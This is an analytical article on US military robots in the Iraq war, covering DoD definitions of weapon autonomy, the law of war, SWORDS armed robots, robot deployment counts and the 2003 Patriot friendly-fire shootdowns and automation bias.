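# Military robots and ethical obligations: the US experience in Iraq and the debate over robots in warfare

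## Background: robots, autonomy, the law of war and what an obligation is

A military robot is a powered machine that armed forces use with no crew aboard. The term covers both portable bomb-disposal vehicles and pilotless aircraft with missiles, whether a person or software steers them. The United States and its allies brought very few ground robots when they invaded Iraq in March 2003. Within a few years, US forces there had several thousand, nearly all remotely controlled. During the same war, the US Army funded research into armed robots that would obey the laws of war by themselves.

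Both developments raise the question of whom the rules on firing bind when a machine fires, and who is responsible if the shot breaks them. Being responsible here means having to explain the act and bear the blame, the punishment or the duty to compensate. The answer is fairly settled for a soldier with a rifle. The rules bind the soldier, a court martial can punish her for breaking them, and it can also punish an officer who ordered an unlawful shot. Putting a camera, a radio link and a large body of software between the soldier and the shot makes the answer less clear, to a degree that depends on which parts of the decision the software handles.

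### From remote control to autonomy

An army might guard a checkpoint on the road into a town with a tracked vehicle that has cameras, a heat sensor and a machine gun. The vehicle stands behind concrete barriers. Cars come up the road all day, and most of them carry families, but once in a long while one might carry a bomb. The army could operate the gun in at least four ways.

An army could guard a checkpoint by remote control, with a soldier in a bunker who watches a camera picture on a screen, aims the gun with a joystick and decides on every shot. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that sets US policy on these weapons, uses the term "remotely operated platform" for a craft or vehicle under the active control of an operator who is not physically on it. The soldier in the bunker is safer than one who stands at the barrier with a rifle and probably sees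 less, but the choice to fire is just as much hers.

The army could instead let software watch the road and have a soldier approve each attack. The software detects a car that fails to slow down, tracks it, marks it on the screen and points the gun, but the gun does not fire until she approves that car as a target. The Department of Defense calls such a weapon semi-autonomous. Its directive lets the machine find, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, and time the shot. The operator must still select a specific target, which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. A soldier who approves the white pickup at the second barrier has therefore selected a target, but if she sets the gun in the morning to fire on white pickups, she has not, and the gun is no longer semi-autonomous.

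The next arrangement is human supervision with a veto, in which the machine selects the car and opens fire on its own while the soldier watches and can stop it. If she does nothing, the gun fires, whereas under the approval arrangement it would not. A car at 60 kilometres an hour covers the last hundred metres to the barrier in six seconds, which is all the time the soldier has to notice what the gun is about to do, work out whether it is a mistake and press the button. The Department defines an "operator-supervised" weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That makes sense for a battery that fires at a long stream of incoming rockets, but it is hard to see how much harm a veto would prevent when the gun fires one burst into one family car.

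Finally, the soldier could switch the gun on and do something else. The Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) found that this definition differs from the Department's 2012 version only in dropping the word "human" before "operator". The change seems less significant than it sounds, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

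The Department also counts the supervised gun as autonomous, because it can select and attack targets without further input even when a soldier is watching. The main division in the range is therefore between weapons that need a person's approval to attack and weapons that attack unless a person vetoes it. The definition does not require a weapon to be intelligent or to look like a soldier. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence and that many military drones are not autonomous. A heat sensor that triggers a gun would arguably qualify as autonomous. How much the responsible person knows also changes along the range. At the autonomous end, Anews notes, the operator may not know which target the weapon will strike, or when or where.

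Soldiers and officials often describe autonomy in terms of a loop. A human "in the loop" starts each attack, a human "on the loop" can stop one, and a human "out of the loop" does neither. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, says the US military revised its targeting doctrine that April, describing its current practice as in the loop but envisioning future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the checkpoint example, this would replace human approval with a human veto. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

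US policy as of 2023 did not forbid the autonomous checkpoint gun, but it required approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before the military fielded it. The Department of Defense exempted some supervised weapons that defend staffed installations against sudden or massed attack, but only if they select "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. A supervised gun that shoots down rockets over a base could therefore go through ordinary procurement, while one that picks out people on foot would need the senior officials' approval. A car with a driver is hard to classify because it is equipment with a person inside.

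### The law of war and the rules of engagement

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, is the international rules on conduct in armed conflict. It applies to the checkpoint gun in all four arrangements. States disagree about whether autonomous weapons need new rules, but Anews points out that the existing law already covers them. Four of the law's principles matter here.

The principle of military necessity permits an army to use the force it needs to defeat its enemy, provided that no other rule of the law of war forbids that force. It is why soldiers may stop cars on a public road, and why they may shoot a man who is driving a bomb at them. An officer cannot use necessity to defend the deliberate shooting of civilians, because the states that agreed to ban such shootings had already taken military needs into account.

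Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians as such. Civilians lose that protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. This makes checkpoints difficult, because a bomber wears ordinary clothes and drives an ordinary car, just like a civilian who has not seen the sign, whose brakes have failed, or who speeds up because he has heard shooting behind him. A sensor can measure each car's speed accurately, but the bomber and the civilian may be driving at the same speed.

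Suppose the gun, or the soldier, is right about the bomber, but a full bus is standing in the next lane. The principle of proportionality bans the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Applying it takes judgement, because there is no agreed unit for comparing bus passengers with the safety of a checkpoint. The test is what the attacker expected at the time of the decision, even if the actual outcome is far better or worse. Under remote control, the attacker is the soldier at the screen, who can see the bus. It is much less clear whose expectation counts when a soldier switched the gun on to fire autonomously at six in the morning and the bus arrived at noon. She may have had a general idea of the day's traffic, but nobody had formed any expectation about this bus.

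The last principle requires feasible precautions to protect civilians. Attackers have to check what they are attacking, choose means that spare civilians where they can, give warning where circumstances allow, and call off an attack that turns out to be a mistake. At a checkpoint, many of these precautions are taken before any car appears. Putting up lights and signs in the local language, building a bend into the approach to slow drivers, and deciding not to put an autonomous gun there would all reduce how often anyone has to guess a driver's intentions.

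Whether a machine could apply these principles is disputed. Anews reports that the UN human rights office, ahead of a conference in November 2026, raised concerns about whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that autonomous weapons make compliance harder because their effects are difficult to predict and limit.

Rules of engagement, unlike the law of war, are a military's own orders on when and how its troops may use force in a given operation. A commander can change them quickly, and they are often stricter than the law. At the checkpoint, the law of war might allow a soldier to fire at once on a driver she reasonably takes for an attacker, while her rules of engagement require her to signal first, then fire a warning shot, then aim at the engine. If she skips the warning shot and the driver really was a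 bomber, she has disobeyed orders but may not have broken the law of war. A commander cannot use rules of engagement to permit what the law forbids. The Department of Defense therefore lists the two separately among the requirements that people who use these weapons must follow.

Rules of engagement can be easier to write into software than the principle of proportionality. A rule of engagement may specify a distance and a sequence of steps, which a programmer can copy directly, but proportionality specifies nothing that concrete.

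### Three meanings of "the machine has an obligation"

Someone might say that the gun at the checkpoint has an obligation not to fire on civilians. This could mean three different things, and a lot of confusion in the debate comes from switching between them.

It might mean only that the gun's behaviour matches the rule, so it does not fire when civilians drive up. This can be called conformity. Engineers can test for it by sending a thousand cars past the sensor and counting the errors, and a good result is a reason to trust the gun on similar roads with similar traffic. But conformity requires very little, since even a gun with a flat battery conforms to a rule against firing on civilians.

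A stronger claim is that the rule binds the gun itself, so that when it fires on a family the gun has failed in its own duty, separate from any failure by its owner or programmer. A speed limit, by contrast, binds the driver and not the car, even if the car has a limiter that makes speeding impossible. An obligation may not require a human mind, because treaties bind states, and a state is not a person with a mind. But states make treaties and consent to them, so anyone who thinks a rule binds a gun needs to explain what takes the place of that consent. US policy binds only people. The Department of Defense puts the duty to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement on "persons who authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" the weapons. Its requirements for the weapons, such as ending an engagement or asking for further input if they cannot stay within the commander's intended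 limits of time and place, are instructions to the people who design and test them.

The strongest claim is that people could rightly blame the gun for breaking the rule. Blame requires more than a binding rule. If a speedometer fails without warning, the speed limit still binds the driver, but most people would excuse him for speeding. Philosophers use "moral agent" for a being, such as an ordinary adult, that can both have obligations and deserve blame for failing to meet them. It is hard even to say what blaming the gun would involve. The army could take it apart, but it would do the same to a gun with a worn barrel, and nobody would call that a punishment.

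Showing that a machine conforms to rules does not show that it can bear blame, and confusing the two can let people avoid responsibility. For example, a manufacturer might show in tests that its robotic gun follows the rules, and people might begin to speak of the gun's ethical obligations. If the gun then killed a family, the officer who posted it there could say that it had failed in those obligations. If the gun cannot bear the blame and the officer does not accept it, nobody is held to account for the deaths. Some philosophers speak of a genuine responsibility gap when a machine has caused a wrong and no person can fairly be held responsible for it.

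Different kinds of evidence bear on the three meanings. Experiments can show that software conforms to a rule, but they cannot show that the rule binds the software or that the software deserves blame. Records from Iraq can establish who operated the robots, and incident investigations can establish how people and automated weapons failed together. A survey can show whom the public would blame, who may not be the party that deserves it. Whether a machine could have a duty of its own is mainly a philosophical question, and whom the rules bind at present is a legal one.

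### Roboethics

Roboethics is the study of the ethical questions involved in designing, making and using robots. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio probably coined the word, and researchers held the first international symposium on the subject in 2004, within a year of the invasion of Iraq.

Roboethics in this sense is an ethics for people. Whether an officer should post an armed robot on a road that families use, and whether an engineer should sell her one, are questions of roboethics even if the robot has no sense of right and wrong. Machine ethics, as researchers usually call ethics programmed into a robot, aims to keep the machine's own behaviour within ethical rules. The main example from the Iraq years is the American roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a software component that checks each proposed lethal action against coded rules and blocks any that breaks them.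 Even if machine ethics succeeded, people would still have to make ethical decisions, such as choosing the speed below which the checkpoint gun holds its fire.

### Chronology

- **March 2003:** A US-led coalition invades Iraq.
- **November 2012:** Eleven months after the US military withdrawal from Iraq, the Department of Defense issues a directive on autonomy in weapons.
- **January 2023:** The Department replaces that directive with a new version and keeps the definition of an autonomous weapon almost word for word.
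- **June 2026:** President Trump orders an update of the directive within 90 days, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* (2026); AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) describes the 2023 version as still current at that point.
- **November 2026:** In Geneva the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agree to work towards an accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, as The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports, but Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that they gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

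## What the deployment record from Iraq shows

Most of the ground robots that US forces used in Iraq were unarmed machines for finding and destroying bombs, steered by a soldier nearby. Published counts for 2007 and 2008 range from just under 2,000 to about 12,000. Much of the difference arises because some people counted robots bought, others counted robots shipped, and others counted robots present in one war or in two.

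### How many robots there were

The best series of yearly robot totals is in the *NDIA Briefing* (2007) from the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office, which managed ground robots for the Army and the Marine Corps. It combines Iraq and Afghanistan, starting with 22 robots in 2003, which it lists under Afghanistan. *Bomb-sniffing robot going to war* (Hannah, 2007), an Associated Press report from that April, covers the same two countries. Stars and Stripes (2007) gives figures for Iraq from a staff sergeant who trained soldiers to use the robots. In The Vindicator's *In Afghanistan, Iraq, robots save American lives*, a colonel from the project office counted the robots the Army "had", wherever they were. StrategyPage's *The Care And Rehabilitation Of Battlefield Robots* (2008) gives a much lower figure for Iraq. The highest comes from P. W. Singer, the political scientist who wrote the widely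 read *Wired for War* (2009), in several essays, including Brookings' *Military Robots and the Laws of War*.

| Source | Area | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic Systems Joint Project Office | Iraq and Afghanistan | 162 | 1,800 | 4,000 | 5,000 | |
| Hannah | Iraq and Afghanistan | about 150 | | | nearly 5,000 | |
| The Vindicator | not stated | 150 | 2,400 | 4,000 (expected) | | |
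| Stars and Stripes | Iraq | 126 | | | over 4,000 | |
| StrategyPage | Iraq, small robots only | | | | nearly 2,000 | |
| Singer, in Brookings | Iraq | 150 | 2,400 | | | about 12,000 |

The figures for 2004 roughly agree. The two figures for 2005 may differ only because the colonel counted at the end of the year and the project office may not have. The fleet was growing so fast that a few months could add several hundred robots.

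The number in Iraq alone in 2007 is harder to establish. If StrategyPage is right, around 3,000 of the 5,000 robots were either in Afghanistan, where the US had far fewer troops, or too big to count as small. Neither seems likely. But the sergeant may have mistaken a total for both wars for the total in Iraq. I would not trust any estimate more precise than "between 2,000 and a little over 4,000".

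Singer's figure of 12,000 is almost certainly not a count of robots in Iraq, although he presented it that way in the Brookings essay. He called it a projection for the end of 2008 in The Wilson Quarterly's *Robots at War*, and the overall US inventory in Brookings' *Wired for War*. An inventory includes machines in warehouses, training centres and repair shops. The figure looks high even for an inventory. Bearden reported in *Military Expanding Role of Robots on the Battlefield* that the military had bought more than 6,000 ground robots since 2003, and Aylward (2018), in *How many robots does it take?*, quoted an Army project manager who said the Army itself had bought more than 7,000 over more than a decade.

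StrategyPage (2007) reported in April that the US had shipped over 6,000 robots to the two wars in three years. That total is consistent with 5,000 being there, since it includes robots that had broken beyond repair or been sent home.

### Why the number rose

The US military deployed robots in Iraq mainly because of roadside bombs. Singer wrote in Brookings' *Robots at War* that by 2006 insurgents there were carrying out about 2,500 roadside bomb attacks a month, and that a typical bomb-disposal team went on more than 600 calls in a tour. Hannah reported that roadside bombs caused more than 70 percent of US casualties in Iraq.

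Staff Sergeant Shawn Baker, who served two tours in Iraq, told Hannah that before his unit had robots, soldiers stood as far back as they could with a rope and dragged hooks over the suspect object, hoping to disarm it or set it off. Two soldiers died doing this. After the robots arrived, nobody in his unit was hurt or killed while disarming a bomb. One unit's experience cannot separate the effect of the robots from better training or luck, but it is obvious why robots would help, since they keep people further from the bomb.

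The military bought the robots in a hurry. In 2004 no single company could build 162 of them, so the project office bought from five, in several configurations. By June 2005 the four services were aiming for 960 bomb-disposal robots of the two main types, according to Defense Industry Daily's *RadioShack Replaced*, and they soon went far past that. Hannah reported planned spending of $1.7 billion over seven years, or a bit over $240 million a year, up from $100 million in fiscal 2004.

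An officer who wanted a new robot could also avoid much of the usual paperwork. The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office's *Ground Robots in War* (2006) describes a fast route in which the military tried a machine in the United States, then for 90 days in the war zone, and sent it through formal procurement only later. Aylward interviewed John Parmentola, the Army research manager who used a similar shortcut to put an explosives sensor called Fido on a robot. Parmentola gave three companies half an hour each to present, chose a winner within two hours, and had a tested prototype 90 days after the money arrived. This speed probably saved lives when the robot was used to check cars for explosives, but the approach worked less well when the Army tried it with a robot carrying a machine gun.

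Repair shops kept the fleet going. The Robotic Systems Joint Project Office reported 16,000 repairs in a year for Iraq, about four for every robot it then had in both wars. Foster-Miller, which made one of the two main models and sold spare parts for it, described the machines in the shops as bomb-damaged. But StrategyPage attributed only 20 percent of the damage to combat and the rest to operators, who often overloaded the robot's arm.

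The office's figures for robots lost are hard to reconcile. In October 2006 it said that more than a thousand had been destroyed, but a year later it put losses in Iraq for all of 2006 at 150. Both could be true only if the military lost most of the other 850 in Afghanistan or in earlier years, when it owned few robots. More likely, the larger number includes wrecks that mechanics rebuilt.

### A bomb-disposal mission, decision by decision

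US forces in Iraq mainly used two robots, iRobot's PackBot, which weighed about 24 kilograms, and Foster-Miller's TALON, which weighed about 45. Both ran on tracks and carried cameras and a jointed arm with a gripper. If a patrol reported a heap of rubbish by a road with a wire sticking out of it, soldiers could send a robot to inspect it.

The first decision is whether to send a robot or a person. By 2006 the standing procedure in Iraq was to send the robot first, and a technician put on a bomb suit and went in on foot only where the terrain stopped the robot. *The Quiet Professional* (Carpenter, 2013) explains that junior members of bomb-disposal teams, unusually for the military, give their views during a mission, but the team leader makes the decision.

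An operator then drives the robot to the heap while watching its camera picture, and he has to be fairly near. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a paper by a US Army lieutenant colonel at the Naval War College, explains why. A satellite link to the United States would delay the picture by about a quarter of a second and the returning command by another quarter. A robot at a slow walking pace covers 18 inches in that time, so it could hit the bomb before an order to stop reached it. Concrete and steel also weaken the radio signal, so in a town the operator might have to be within a few dozen yards.

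When the robot reaches the heap, the operator looks at it from several sides, perhaps moves some rubbish with the gripper, and decides whether it is a bomb. A Fido sensor adds a reading to his screen, but the reading is not conclusive because nearby smoke or explosive residue can trigger the sensor. If he and the team leader think it is a bomb, they choose how to deal with it. Usually the robot's arm places a block of plastic explosive against the device. The team then has to make sure nobody is near, decide when to set off the charge, and send the robot back to look for a second bomb before anyone reopens the road.

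People make every important decision in bomb disposal, and the robot carries it out. Carpenter calls these robots "semiautonomous", which can mislead a reader who knows how the Pentagon uses that word for weapons. Here it refers to help with movement, as in Shay's example of a robot that stops by itself four inches from a wall even if the operator keeps pushing the joystick. The robot does not pick targets, and the target in this work is an object, not a person. The law of war still requires the team to keep passers-by away from the blast, but nobody has to judge whether a man in a car is a bomber.

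The number of robot missions in Iraq does not show how many lives the robots saved. The project office counted 30,000 missions in 2006, in which teams found and cleared 11,100 bombs. The other 63 percent of missions were not all wasted, because somebody had to check those objects too. But without robots, soldiers would not have walked up to all 30,000 objects. They would have shot at some, dragged some with a hook and driven around others. Teams also check more objects when checking carries little risk.

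The sergeant in Stars and Stripes said that robots had "conservatively" saved thousands of lives. The project office put US deaths in Iraq at two a day, or about 3,200 by the time he spoke. If robots had saved even 2,000 lives, the toll without them would have been over 60 percent higher. I have seen no study that supports a number like that. A former Marine technician who had lost five TALONs in a seven-month tour was more careful. When Bearden asked whether he would otherwise have lost five soldiers, he said it was a possibility. There is good evidence that robots took over some very dangerous tasks, but little to show how many lives this saved.

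The robots did not remove all the danger. Insurgents watched the teams at work and sometimes used a bomb to draw technicians into a sniper's range.

### Attachment to the robots

Soldiers named many of the robots. An iRobot executive showed Bearden one called Scooby Doo, which had been on 17 bomb missions before insurgents destroyed it. StrategyPage described soldiers who brought a robot's remains to the repair shop in tears, and others who would not send a robot on a suicide mission unless it was really important. If this reluctance were common, it would matter a great deal, because the robots are meant to be expendable and a technician who holds one back may end up walking to the bomb himself.

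Julie Carpenter studied this for her doctorate at the University of Washington. She interviewed 23 current or former US bomb-disposal personnel who had trained with robots and used them in the field, nine in person and 14 over Skype. Each session took about an hour and included a short questionnaire. She recruited participants in 2011, mostly through referrals from other participants but also through social media, e-mails and flyers, and paid each participant $35.

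The participants expected things of their human teammates that they did not expect of the robots. Yet some attributed human traits to the robots, and Carpenter called the resulting tension the "Robot Accommodation Dilemma". PBS NewsHour's *Empathy for military robots could affect outcomes on the battlefield* (2013) reported that the participants often gave the robots names and genders and showed a kind of empathy for them. They told Carpenter they felt frustration, anger and even sadness when they lost a robot, but that this did not affect their work.

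A commander would most like to rely on that last answer, but it is the one the study is least able to establish. Technicians take pride in staying calm, and they may not notice that they once hesitated over a robot, or may not want to tell a stranger. To find out, a researcher would have to compare how they used robots they had named with how they used robots they had not. The sample was also neither random nor limited to Iraq, so the interviews can show that attachment occurs but not how common it was there. Nor does attachment imply that the soldiers thought the robot owed them anything, since people also name boats without expecting anything from them in return.

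### SWORDS, the armed TALON

The US sent three armed ground robots to Iraq. Each robot, called SWORDS, was a TALON with a light machine gun in place of its arm, controlled by an operator at a terminal. The Washington Times (2005) reported that it fired only when the operator pressed a button after identifying a target on camera. Bob Quinn, who ran the TALON business at Foster-Miller, said the only difference from an ordinary soldier was that the operator's weapon was up to half a mile away instead of at his shoulder.

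In January 2005 the Army was preparing to send 18 armed robots to Iraq within about three months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army's Latest Recruits for Iraq*. Instead, Magnuson reported in *First armed ground robot readied for deployment*, it spent two years on safety tests, which officials said would ensure that the gun fired only on command. The Army certified the robot as safe in 2006, and three arrived in Iraq in the summer of 2007. StrategyPage's *Armed Robots Roam Iraq* (2007) put the cost at $200,000 each, including the extra safety systems. The Army had approved 80 more, but *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007) quoted a spokesman saying that a lack of funds was holding them up.

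In April 2008 Popular Mechanics reported that the Army had pulled the three robots off the battlefield almost at once because a gun had started moving without a command. The report was based on remarks by Kevin Fahey, the Army official in charge of ground combat systems. The story spread quickly, but it was wrong about the withdrawal. Fahey told Danger Room that SWORDS was still deployed (*Armed Robots Still in Iraq, But Grounded (Updated)*, 2008), and the Army's project office later confirmed this to Popular Mechanics in a statement that Shay reprints. According to the statement, the 3rd Infantry Division had used the robots for surveillance and guard duty but had not used the machine gun in combat. The project office also mentioned unsolved technical issues and a lack of current funding.

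People who were in a position to know disagreed about the uncommanded movements:

- Foster-Miller's spokeswoman told Danger Room that there had been three, all before the 2006 certification. A loose wire caused one and a broken solder joint another. In the third, testers left a robot on a 45-degree slope for two and a half hours, its motor overheated and shut off, and it slid downhill.
- Fahey told a robotics conference that the turret had moved without a command and that "everybody lost confidence in it", according to Magnuson, in *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*. He blamed the rushed development, which had left no time for thorough engineering.
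- Years later, Magnuson, in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, wrote that the body of one robot had moved by itself at a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the deployment.

The company had a product to sell, and its claim that nothing happened after 2006 is hard to reconcile with a demonstration shortly before the robots left in 2007. But Magnuson's later account is second-hand, and he does not date the demonstration. All of the sources agree that no gun ever fired by itself.

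Whatever it was that moved, the commander in Iraq responded by having his soldiers weigh the robots down with sandbags and use them as fixed guns, which defeated their purpose. Quinn complained that if a mobile weapon could not move, "then why not just put it on a tripod". He said the Army had no agreed tactics for armed robots and could not work any out until it had enough of them to train with. *The Role of Robots in National Security*, a 2008 briefing by Purdy, a Pentagon official, lists eight more for special operations forces, but the Army never built its 80. Almost a decade after the deployment, Magnuson found no armed ground robots in the US inventory.

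The SWORDS deployment provides no evidence about machine judgement, although it is sometimes cited as an early test of robot soldiers. The software had no part in choosing targets, and the robots did not fire in combat. The deployment does show a limit of remote control. The Army could require a human to press the button and still have a gun that swung round because of a bad wire. If such a gun had gone off, the shot would not have been the operator's decision. The automated weapon that did kill people during the invasion of Iraq was a much older system, the Patriot air-defence missile.

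Soldiers also reportedly armed small robots themselves. In the best-known story, from Singer's *Wired for War*, one unit straps Claymore mines, which spray steel balls, to MARCbots and drives them towards suspected ambushes. The MARCbot was a cheap wheeled robot with a camera, meant for inspecting possible bombs. The story is plausible because StrategyPage reported that troops had used unarmed robots to carry remotely controlled explosives to targets under fire. But neither account gives a date, a place or an official record, so they are weak evidence that a ground robot killed anyone in Iraq, and if one did, a soldier drove it there and set off the mine.

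### Congress's goal of one-third

Congress had planned for unmanned vehicles on a much larger scale long before SWORDS. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2001 set the armed forces a goal of making one-third of their operational ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The act refers to remotely controlled technology, so a tank operated by a crew in a bunker would have counted, though writers on killer robots often quote the goal as a plan for autonomous weapons.

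The military did not come close to the target. Its thousands of PackBots and TALONs did not count, because a robot that a soldier can carry is not a combat vehicle. For larger machines, the Army was relying on Future Combat Systems, a programme worth more than $160 billion that included armed robotic vehicles. By October 2007 the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office had listed two of those vehicles as deferred, and the Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009. One of the few parts it kept was a small unarmed robot based on the PackBot. In 2018 Aylward described the Army's plans for three standard robots, the heaviest about 1,000 pounds, for jobs such as scouting and clearing bombs.

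Money and changing priorities explain part of the failure, but engineers also had not worked out how to make the robots drive themselves reliably. In 2006 the Robotic Systems Joint Project Office was still asking industry for help with vehicles that could move safely around people and traffic and cope with ditches and bad weather. A year later its list of challenges included depth perception and an "autonomy decision algorithm". Soldiers in Iraq still had to steer the Army's robots around walls, but by then the Army was also paying for research into how an armed robot might apply the law of war.

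## Incidents with automated weapons, from the Patriot deaths of 2003 to current wars

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. A Patriot battery uses a radar, a control station and several launchers to shoot down missiles and aircraft. Unlike SWORDS, which had no software for choosing targets, the Patriot had a computer that classified the objects on its radar. Both shootdowns began with a wrong classification, and soldiers could have prevented both.

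### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown. A Tornado bomber with a crew of two was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Sources give different dates because it was just before midnight on 22 March in Greenwich but almost three in the morning on 23 March in Kuwait.

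The Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and a few other signs. One class was the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar and therefore threatens the Patriot crew themselves. The criteria for this class covered the many types that exist worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had. They were so broad that the Tornado met them when its pilot began his descent towards the base.

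The identification equipment should have prevented the mistake. Military aircraft carry a device called IFF, for "identification friend or foe", that replies automatically to a coded signal. The battery sent the encrypted signal, Mode 4, and got no reply. The inquiry board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen did not know their aircraft was not replying. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment.

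The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile on their screen, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and its training focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. They fired, and their missile instantly killed both airmen aboard the Tornado. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But a habit of waiting would be dangerous against real missiles.

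The crew also had almost nobody to ask, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. In its summary, the board used "autonomous" to mean that the battery was operating cut off from other units. The software classified the Tornado as a threat, but the crew decided to fire.

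### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before any Patriot fired. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Commanders kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody switched a launcher back to ready. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's effort to improve its operators' vigilance after the shootdowns.

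On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that one Patriot battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, where operators made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile, and its crew decided it was heading for them and the unit they were defending. Each report made the other operators more confident that they were tracking a missile.

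The two batteries' agreement should have reassured their crews less. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". If the two radars created the track this way, the second battery's report was not an independent check on the first. Hawley also attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. He adds that the interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found White's aircraft instead.

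Accounts differ on whether anybody ordered the shot. According to Central Command, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to Hawley, the tactical director there ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or did not remember, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley's version fits better with the recommendation of the Army's board of inquiry that the director be reprimanded for failing to stop the engagement, not for ordering it. If Hawley is right, the software selected the target and a person set off the attack without meaning to.

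### Automation bias

People often trust a machine's output too much, even when they have or could find information that contradicts it. This is called automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the bias depends on the design of the system and the organisation around it as well as on the user. A nervous beginner or an overconfident expert may defer to a machine, and so may anyone whose employer has taught them that the machine is right.

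The Army trusted the Patriot's software and trained its crews to do the same. The crew that shot down the Tornado also had little information to contradict the computer, since the aircraft did not answer the IFF signal and headquarters was hard to reach. It therefore seems a little unfair to blame the error on the crew's own bias.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The batteries also wrongly attacked two aircraft, which is only one for every 20,500 sorties but 18 percent of the 11 targets they attacked. (*Machine Failing* counts three incidents in 12 engagements because it includes a US F-16 pilot who fired on a Patriot battery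 after its radar locked on to him.) So a soldier could not safely trust the missile symbol when it appeared, even though the computer hardly ever mistook an aircraft for a missile.

Hawley traces the problem to a decision from the Cold War. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there are few friendly aircraft to hit. His early studies found the mode too "brittle" for ordinary air defence, meaning it handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. In 1991, however, the Army used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for people to manage each step. The Army was very pleased with the Patriot after that war, and then reduced both the training and the experience of its crews.

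Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning of trouble. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in Iraq. Hawley is not a neutral judge of his own forecast, but the Defense Science Board also concluded that crews needed more control and a different kind of training.

More human control may not help much if the operator has nothing to do until they must suddenly intervene. The general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people are very bad at watching a machine for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment. US policy had for years required "positive human control" over such systems, but in his experience this could mean little more than having someone sit at the console. He argues that an automated weapon with an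 inadequately trained crew is, in practice, fully automated. This is a serious objection to relying on a human veto, although it applies less to slow decisions made by people with good information.

### What the inquiries blamed and whom the military punished

Besides the faulty IFF and the missing codes, the British board blamed the broad missile criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the battery's isolation, the planning of air routes and misleading instructions to aircrew. The Patriot crew had followed their rules of engagement, but the board found that those rules were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

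Central Command put more weight on the British aircraft's transponder. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command's investigators found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline. The two findings are compatible, but the American press release contained little about the Patriot's faults.

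The military already knew about some of those faults. The Defense Science Board said Mode 4 IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. According to *Machine Failing*, operational testers had identified the risk of the Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or covered it in operator training. The study blames the way the Army bought software. Raytheon, the main contractor, left most feedback from soldiers until the end of development, when changing the basic design was too expensive. This does not excuse every choice the crews made, but several important decisions were made years before the war and far from Iraq.

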